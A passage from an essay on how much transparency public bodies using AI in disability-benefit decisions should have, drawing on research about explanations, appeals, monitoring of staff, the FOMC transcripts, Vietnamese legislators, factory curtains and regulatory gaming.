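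Explanations made no significant difference in either direction. This counts against the hope that an explanation will make a hurried caseworker careful, and equally against the claim that explanations make people decide worse.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies and found that participants seldom had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, and participants got no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback.

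Feedback seemed to matter most when people also got explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (likely range 0.11 to 0.48). With both, the pair did better by 0.3, but the likely range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes no benefit. Only 24 results came from experiments with both, and no study had varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

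The −0.31 compares the pair with the better of the person and the AI working alone, not with a similar pair that got no explanation, so it doesn't measure whether explanations do harm. At most, it suggests that people can't make good use of an explanation until they have learned when the system tends to be wrong. This seems plausible, because a wrong recommendation can come with an explanation as fluent as a right one.

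It is hard for caseworkers in a benefits office to learn this by experience. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim finds out months later, and only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result. The office could help by telling caseworkers the results of appeals. It also needs test files with planted errors to measure its reviewers, and it could show each reviewer the right answers afterwards.

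All of these experiments were about helping the person who decides, but courts and claimants read the reasons afterwards. An explanation that doesn't help the caseworker could still show the claimant what to dispute. If an office worried that explanations made its staff trust the AI too much, it could store them for claimants and auditors and have caseworkers form their own view before seeing them.

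### When appeals make up for extra errors

Public bodies hear appeals, so a system whose mistakes are easier to find may end up with fewer uncorrected mistakes, even if it makes more at first. Debates about accuracy usually cover only the first decision.

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims and can choose between two systems. The opaque one gets 5 percent wrong, or 500 claims. Few people can tell what went wrong, so appeals correct only a tenth of them, and 450 errors remain. The legible one gets 7 percent wrong, or 700 claims, but its letters show people what to challenge, so appeals correct half, and 350 errors remain. The legible system is less accurate, but it leaves 100 fewer people with the wrong result.

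If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong at first and *c* is the share of those errors that appeals correct, the share still wrong after appeals is *e* × (1 − *c*). In this example, that is 0.07 × 0.5, or 3.5 percent, for the legible system and 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent, for the opaque one. With these initial error rates, and with appeals correcting 10 percent of the opaque system's errors, the legible system ends with fewer wrong decisions if appeals correct more than about 36 percent of its errors.

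These figures are invented, and a larger loss of accuracy would be harder for appeals to offset. If the legible system were right 60 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, as in the OpenAI experiment, appeals would have to correct more than 55 percent of the legible system's errors. If a separate translator could keep nearly all the accuracy, as Kim and Lee's did, almost any improvement in appeals would be enough.

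Correcting half of all errors is also difficult, because people have to appeal before an error can be corrected, and many are ill, busy or afraid of making things worse. If only a fifth of the people affected appealed, even a perfect appeal body would leave 560 of the 700 errors in place, more than the opaque system's 450.

Nobody appeals because they received money they weren't entitled to, so appeals correct only wrongful refusals. Suppose half of each system's errors are wrongful awards, and appeals correct a tenth of the opaque system's wrongful refusals and half of the legible system's. The opaque system then leaves fewer errors in total, 475 against 525, but the legible system leaves fewer people wrongly refused, 175 against 225. Which system is better depends on how a society weighs leaving a disabled person without support against paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify, and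 that is a decision for a legislature more than for a vendor.

Delay can also reverse the result. The 350 people who win their appeals against the legible system may have gone without money for months, compared with only 50 under the opaque one. If a late correction does more than a third as much harm as an uncorrected error, the opaque system does less harm overall. The long waits in Australia and the Netherlands make that plausible. The appeal body can also make mistakes. If clearer letters led it to overturn 100 more sound decisions, the legible system's advantage would disappear.

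However, the calculation assumes that the number of errors stays the same every year. If 200 of the legible system's 700 errors came from one fault, such as a limit that cuts off the last pages of long files, a run of similar appeals might reveal it. If the office then fixed the fault, the system would make 500 errors, no more than the opaque one, and people who never appealed would also benefit. This works only if the office looks for patterns in the appeals it loses, which the Australian department didn't do.

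An office can also make mistakes easier to find without changing its model or its accuracy. It could attach the AI summary to every refusal letter, along with a list of the documents in the file that marks any the summary doesn't mention. The woman whose specialist's letter went missing would see the problem at once. If this raised the share of errors corrected on appeal from 10% to 30%, the opaque system would also leave only 350 errors uncorrected.

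## Whether institutions decide worse when they are watched

Attaching the AI summary to every refusal letter might change how caseworkers decide, even though it wouldn't affect the model's accuracy. A caseworker who knows that a claimant's lawyer will compare his decision with the summary might read the file more carefully. He might also decide that it is safest to agree with the system, because nobody is likely to ask him why he agreed.

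Officials who defend secrecy usually predict something like the second reaction. They also warn that people will exploit published rules, that staff will write mainly to protect themselves, and that extra procedure will slow everything down. An institution could have all of these problems even if openness did not make its model less accurate.

### Watching results and watching actions

Economists have reason to doubt such warnings, because Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when an employer worries about an employee slacking, more information about the employee never hurts the employer. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) found an exception for experts who want to look competent. He argues that seeing the consequences of an expert's actions helps, but seeing the actions themselves can make the expert's decisions worse.

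His numerical example can be applied to a benefits office. Suppose half of all claims are false and half of the caseworkers are skilled. A skilled caseworker recognises every false claim, but on genuine claims his impression is no better than a coin toss. An unskilled caseworker's impression is no better than a coin toss on any claim. Nobody, including the caseworkers themselves, knows who is skilled, and each caseworker wants the manager to think well of him.

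Suppose the manager sees every decision and later learns the truth about the claim. If caseworkers follow their impressions, she can draw these conclusions:

| Decision | The claim was | Chance that the caseworker is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | False | 2 in 3 |
| Refused | Genuine | 1 in 2 |
| Allowed | False | None |
| Allowed | Genuine | 1 in 2 |

Refusing a claim never makes a caseworker look worse than allowing it, and sometimes makes him look better. A caseworker who believes a claimant therefore has a reason to refuse her anyway. Once all caseworkers reason this way, their decisions no longer depend on what they think of the claims. The decisions are then right half the time, and the manager can't tell from them which caseworkers are skilled.

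If the manager sees only whether each decision was right, a caseworker does best by following his impression, which makes him right five times in eight. She also learns about his skill, because a correct decision raises the chance that he is skilled to 60 percent and a mistake lowers it to about 33 percent.

Being watched does harm here because one answer is better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled caseworkers in this example were equally good at recognising false and genuine claims, they could follow their impressions even while the manager watched. An AI recommendation might create a similar imbalance. Agreeing with a system the office has praised looks competent, while disagreeing with it looks competent only if somebody later shows the system was wrong.

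In disability cases, nobody usually sees whether a decision was right, so managers may monitor what is easy to count, such as overrides and minutes per file. An audit in which experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again would give managers better evidence of whether the original decisions were right. Prat finds that information about actions and information about consequences can complement each other, which is a reason to measure consequences whenever actions are monitored.

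### Central bankers on the record

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the central bank to be more open, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for new ones. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

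*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares the four years before the discovery with the four years after. It uses software that sorts words into topics, and it analyses each half of the meeting separately. In the policy discussion, each member made about one fewer statement per meeting after the discovery, a 16 percent fall. Members also asked fewer questions, spoke at greater length and cited more numbers.

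The economy changed over those years, though, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen and his co-authors therefore looked at whether less experienced members changed more than experienced ones, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build. They found two effects:

- **Discipline.** Members prepare for weeks for the opening discussion of the economy. Newcomers began to cite more numbers there and cover a wider range of topics. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the system, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by an extra amount equal to half the earlier average.
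- **Conformity.** In the policy discussion, Greenspan gave his view first and the others responded. Newcomers made fewer statements there, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with him.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after the change, including over what Greenspan talked about at the following meeting. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. When they repeated the test with a false date for the change, October 1990, they found no similar pattern.

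Greenspan's fear was therefore partly justified, but he had overlooked the benefit. The study can't show whether the committee set better interest rates afterwards, because it measured influence over the topics discussed rather than the quality of decisions. Members who prepare well but hesitate to contradict the chairman could still make a bad decision.

### Who does the punishing

Openness can also expose people to someone other than the public. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran 2012) reports an experiment in the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. Delegates question ministers in public twice a year, though most stay silent. The researchers randomly chose 144 of 462 delegates, and a leading online newspaper gave each of them a page with their speeches, their questions and a scorecard, updated daily.

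On average, the pages didn't change how delegates behaved. But in places with the highest rate of internet subscriptions, about 8 percent, delegates with pages asked fewer questions and criticised ministers less than delegates without them. Delegates with pages were also 10 percent less likely to win re-election in 2011. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted. The leadership had not renominated some of these delegates and had placed others in districts that were harder to win.

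In the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) disputes this reading. He calculates that for more than 80 percent of delegates the same results predict a positive effect, though one too small to distinguish from zero. He also points out that the two groups already differed before the experiment. The evidence of harm is therefore limited to a few well-connected provinces, and Malesky and colleagues themselves call that part of their findings more speculative.

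They contrast Vietnam with Uganda, which holds competitive elections. In a pilot study there, legislators who received scorecards were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions. The comparison is loose, but it seems reasonable that people respond to whoever controls their careers. A caseworker's promotion depends on his managers, not on claimants. If a minister wanted fewer awards, publishing each caseworker's decisions would mainly help managers find the generous caseworkers. Publishing figures only for whole offices would avoid this.

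### Factory workers behind a curtain

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could see across floors as long as several football pitches. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers for a month. Their colleagues taught them quicker methods and told them to switch to the official ones whenever a manager approached. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and one worker wrote on the progress board every hour that the line had made exactly 240 units, apparently without checking.

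Bernstein then had curtains put around two randomly chosen lines, each used by two shifts, and left 28 other line-shifts in view. Over the next five months, the curtained lines went from about 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the others stayed at about 218. The night shift thought the curtain was there for the day shift's benefit, so feeling specially chosen probably doesn't explain the night shift's improvement. Workers told the researchers that they could now fix small problems themselves, try out ideas and work without interruption.

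Engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers. The curtains hid actions and left results visible, as Prat recommends, although his theory is about experts trying to look clever rather than factory workers. Only two physical lines had curtains, so the exact size of the gain may be due to chance.

An office can't assume that privacy would help its caseworkers in the same way. A shortcut that damaged a device on the production line would tend to show up as a defect. The obvious shortcut in a benefits office is to sign decisions without opening the medical letters, which would increase the number of decisions per hour and produce no visible defect. Caseworkers could safely have more privacy only if somebody regularly checked the quality of their decisions.

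### Rules that cheats could use

Gaming is a different problem, because the harm comes from outsiders who use the information, not from officials who know they are being watched. Prat also separates the two. Voters may agree not to know military secrets so that hostile countries can't learn them, but they then have less control over the people who keep the secrets.

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how the US securities regulator uses machine learning to find suspicious filings. The environmental regulator is experimenting with software that chooses which sites to inspect. Karanicolas advises agencies to lean towards openness and withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest in knowing.

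This test is sensible but general. A more practical test is whether a cheat could change what the system looks at without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. If a tax office announces that it examines every return with more than $5,000 of business expenses, cheats will claim $4,999. They would learn almost nothing useful from the system's purpose, data sources, error rate, or how often it leads to investigations of different groups. The office could also announce that it checks 5 percent of returns at random, since nobody can plan around a random check and knowing about it may deter some people.

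Sometimes the reaction to disclosure is welcome. If factory owners learn that inspectors go first to sites with missing pollution readings, some will repair their monitors. Rules about who is entitled to a benefit should always be public, because honest people need them to apply.

A prompt may contain both kinds of information. An instruction to find out how far the claimant can walk merely repeats the entitlement rule. An instruction to treat certain phrases as signs of fraud would become useless soon after publication, because dishonest applicants would drop the phrases while honest ones who had never read the prompt would keep using them and attract suspicion.

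A confidential audit lets an auditor examine the secret thresholds without revealing them to cheats. She could report publicly, for example, that one threshold leads to twice as many investigations of immigrants without finding more fraud, and the office could replace it. An agency that refuses even a confidential audit needs a better excuse than the risk that people will game the system. The Dutch government used that excuse for SyRI and lost in court.

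Confidentiality has limits. A person accused of fraud still needs to see the evidence against her, even if it reveals confidential information. Confidentiality also does little to reduce conformity, because a caseworker who fears for his career may worry more about his superiors reading his notes than about the public reading them.

### Three years to change one number

Caputo calls the burden of government's accumulated duties to explain itself the "scrutability tax". The burden includes delay, expense and defensive paperwork, and it makes government more remote from the public. His main example is the revised American limit on fine particles in the air. The statute calls for a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the statement for this rule ran to 200 pages.

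Agencies write much of their public reasoning for judges. Caputo argues that they over-document it and answer comments more to survive a lawsuit than to be clear. Their lawyers concentrate on technical submissions from companies that might sue, even if an advocacy campaign has sent a million form letters. A requirement meant to inform the public can therefore produce a document that few members of the public will read.

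The revision took three years, but it is unclear how much of that time went on openness. At one minute each, reading the 700,000 comments would take about 11,700 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people. Even at five minutes each, a team of about thirty could finish in little more than a year. Settling the science, negotiating with other parts of government and preparing for litigation may well have taken longer, and agencies would have to do some of that even if they worked in private. Some of the delay was probably also useful, since mistakes are easier to correct before a rule takes effect, but people keep breathing polluted air in the meantime.

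AI could make defensive writing worse. Staff time used to put some limit on document length, but a model can produce another hundred pages in minutes. A benefits office that feared lawsuits could attach ten pages of fluent justification to every refusal, and claimants would have more trouble finding the sentence that mattered to them. Limiting the number of pages would help them more than requiring the office to be thorough.

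Checking a system also takes less staff time than documenting every decision at length. If caseworkers spent ten extra minutes writing up each of 50,000 claims, the office would use about 8,300 hours a year. Experienced staff could re-examine a random sample of 1,000 files, at an hour each, in 1,000 hours, and would need hardly any more time if the caseload grew. Caputo expects audits to reduce the overall burden for this kind of reason. Each claimant still needs reasons for the decision on her claim, but they can be short.

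### What secrecy costs

Frank advice leads to better decisions only if it reaches someone willing to act on it, a condition that officials who defend private deliberation often overlook. Government lawyers gave frank advice before the Robodebt scheme began, but because it stayed private, other officials could leave the legal problem out of the Cabinet proposal.

The factory managers lost out too, because their workers had found better methods and kept them secret. The workers did so partly because they lacked the time and data to explain the methods to engineers. A curtain can protect an experiment, but workers on other lines learn nothing from it unless somebody eventually describes the result.

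In democracies, exposure seems to do more good than harm. Malesky and colleagues reviewed the research before turning to Vietnam and concluded that the improvements have tended to outweigh the perverse effects. In several experiments, voters who learned about politicians' criminal records or corruption rewarded and punished them accordingly. Other scholars worry that publicity encourages politicians to pander, and much of the older evidence can't separate cause from effect, because open governments may have better-informed voters to begin with.

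Institutions also depend on people who could withhold their help. A benefits office needs claimants to send private medical evidence, doctors to write candid letters and staff to report faults. Karanicolas argues that involving the public helps agencies keep trust, gain acceptance and discover harms they would otherwise miss. This is his judgement, not a measured effect, but a claimant might understandably hesitate to send her psychiatric records to an office that won't say what system reads them.

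### When software records every step

None of these studies took place in an office where an AI system logs everything, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. Two of them suggest that recording matters less than people's beliefs about who will read the record. The interest-rate committee was taped both before and after October 1993. In Vietnam, transcripts of the question sessions were public before the website made them easy to use, but they were in files of 200 pages or more, and the researchers and their assistants needed over a month to work out who had said what.

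AI makes it easier both to record what staff do and to read the records. A manager who would never have read a year of logs could ask for a ranking of every caseworker and get it the same afternoon. Staff who realise this may start to behave as if they were always being watched, even if nobody has opened the logs yet. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's review of research on observation at work, finds that the focus of observation has shifted from an organisation's results to the detailed activities of individuals. Logs make that shift easier, and Prat's theory suggests that observing activities is riskier than observing results.

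Logging can do harm that the price of storage doesn't reflect. Officials at the humanities agency used disappearing messages, and a caseworker who doesn't want a record of his doubts could discuss a file in the corridor or paste it into a chatbot on his own phone. The log would then show an orderly decision and omit the real reason for it, which could mislead an auditor more than an obvious gap would.

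Greenspan used to visit the central bank's governors individually before meetings. Such talks don't seem to explain the changes after 1993, because the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan. But the visits show how easily people can hold a discussion outside the recorded meeting.

Other caseworkers might do just enough to make the log look right. If the office counts how many medical letters they open, they can open each for one second, much as the factory worker wrote 240 on the board. A test with planted errors is harder to fake, since the only reliable way to pass it is to notice the errors.

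Keeping the model's summaries doesn't discourage anyone from being frank, but keeping a caseworker's questions to a chatbot might, and the law on privilege may come to make the same distinction. Publishing the questions after a delay wouldn't fully solve this. Central bankers changed their behaviour because of transcripts that outsiders couldn't read for five years, and a claimant can't wait that long for the reasons she needs.

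### The cheapest kinds of openness

Publishing results probably does the least harm. An office can report how often auditors disagreed with its decisions, with separate figures for different groups of claimants, without exposing anyone's notes or giving cheats much help. The main expense is the auditors' time.

Keeping the AI summary, model version and prompt with each file also costs little, as does writing a short letter that gives the rule, the decisive evidence and a list of the documents the summary left out. Claimants should get this material automatically, except for the few details that would help someone commit fraud.

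Records of what individual caseworkers open, and for how long, are riskier. Auditors may need them to check whether human review is real, but the office should publish only totals and shouldn't use the records to rank staff. Under tiered disclosure, the office can also share exact fraud thresholds only with auditors. The most harmful forms of oversight are probably live publication of internal discussion, which leads people to talk elsewhere, and long written justifications for every routine decision, which take time away from reading files.

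A caseworker should be able to ask a colleague whether a medical letter looks odd without creating a public document. If the answer changes his decision, he should record the reason in the claimant's file.
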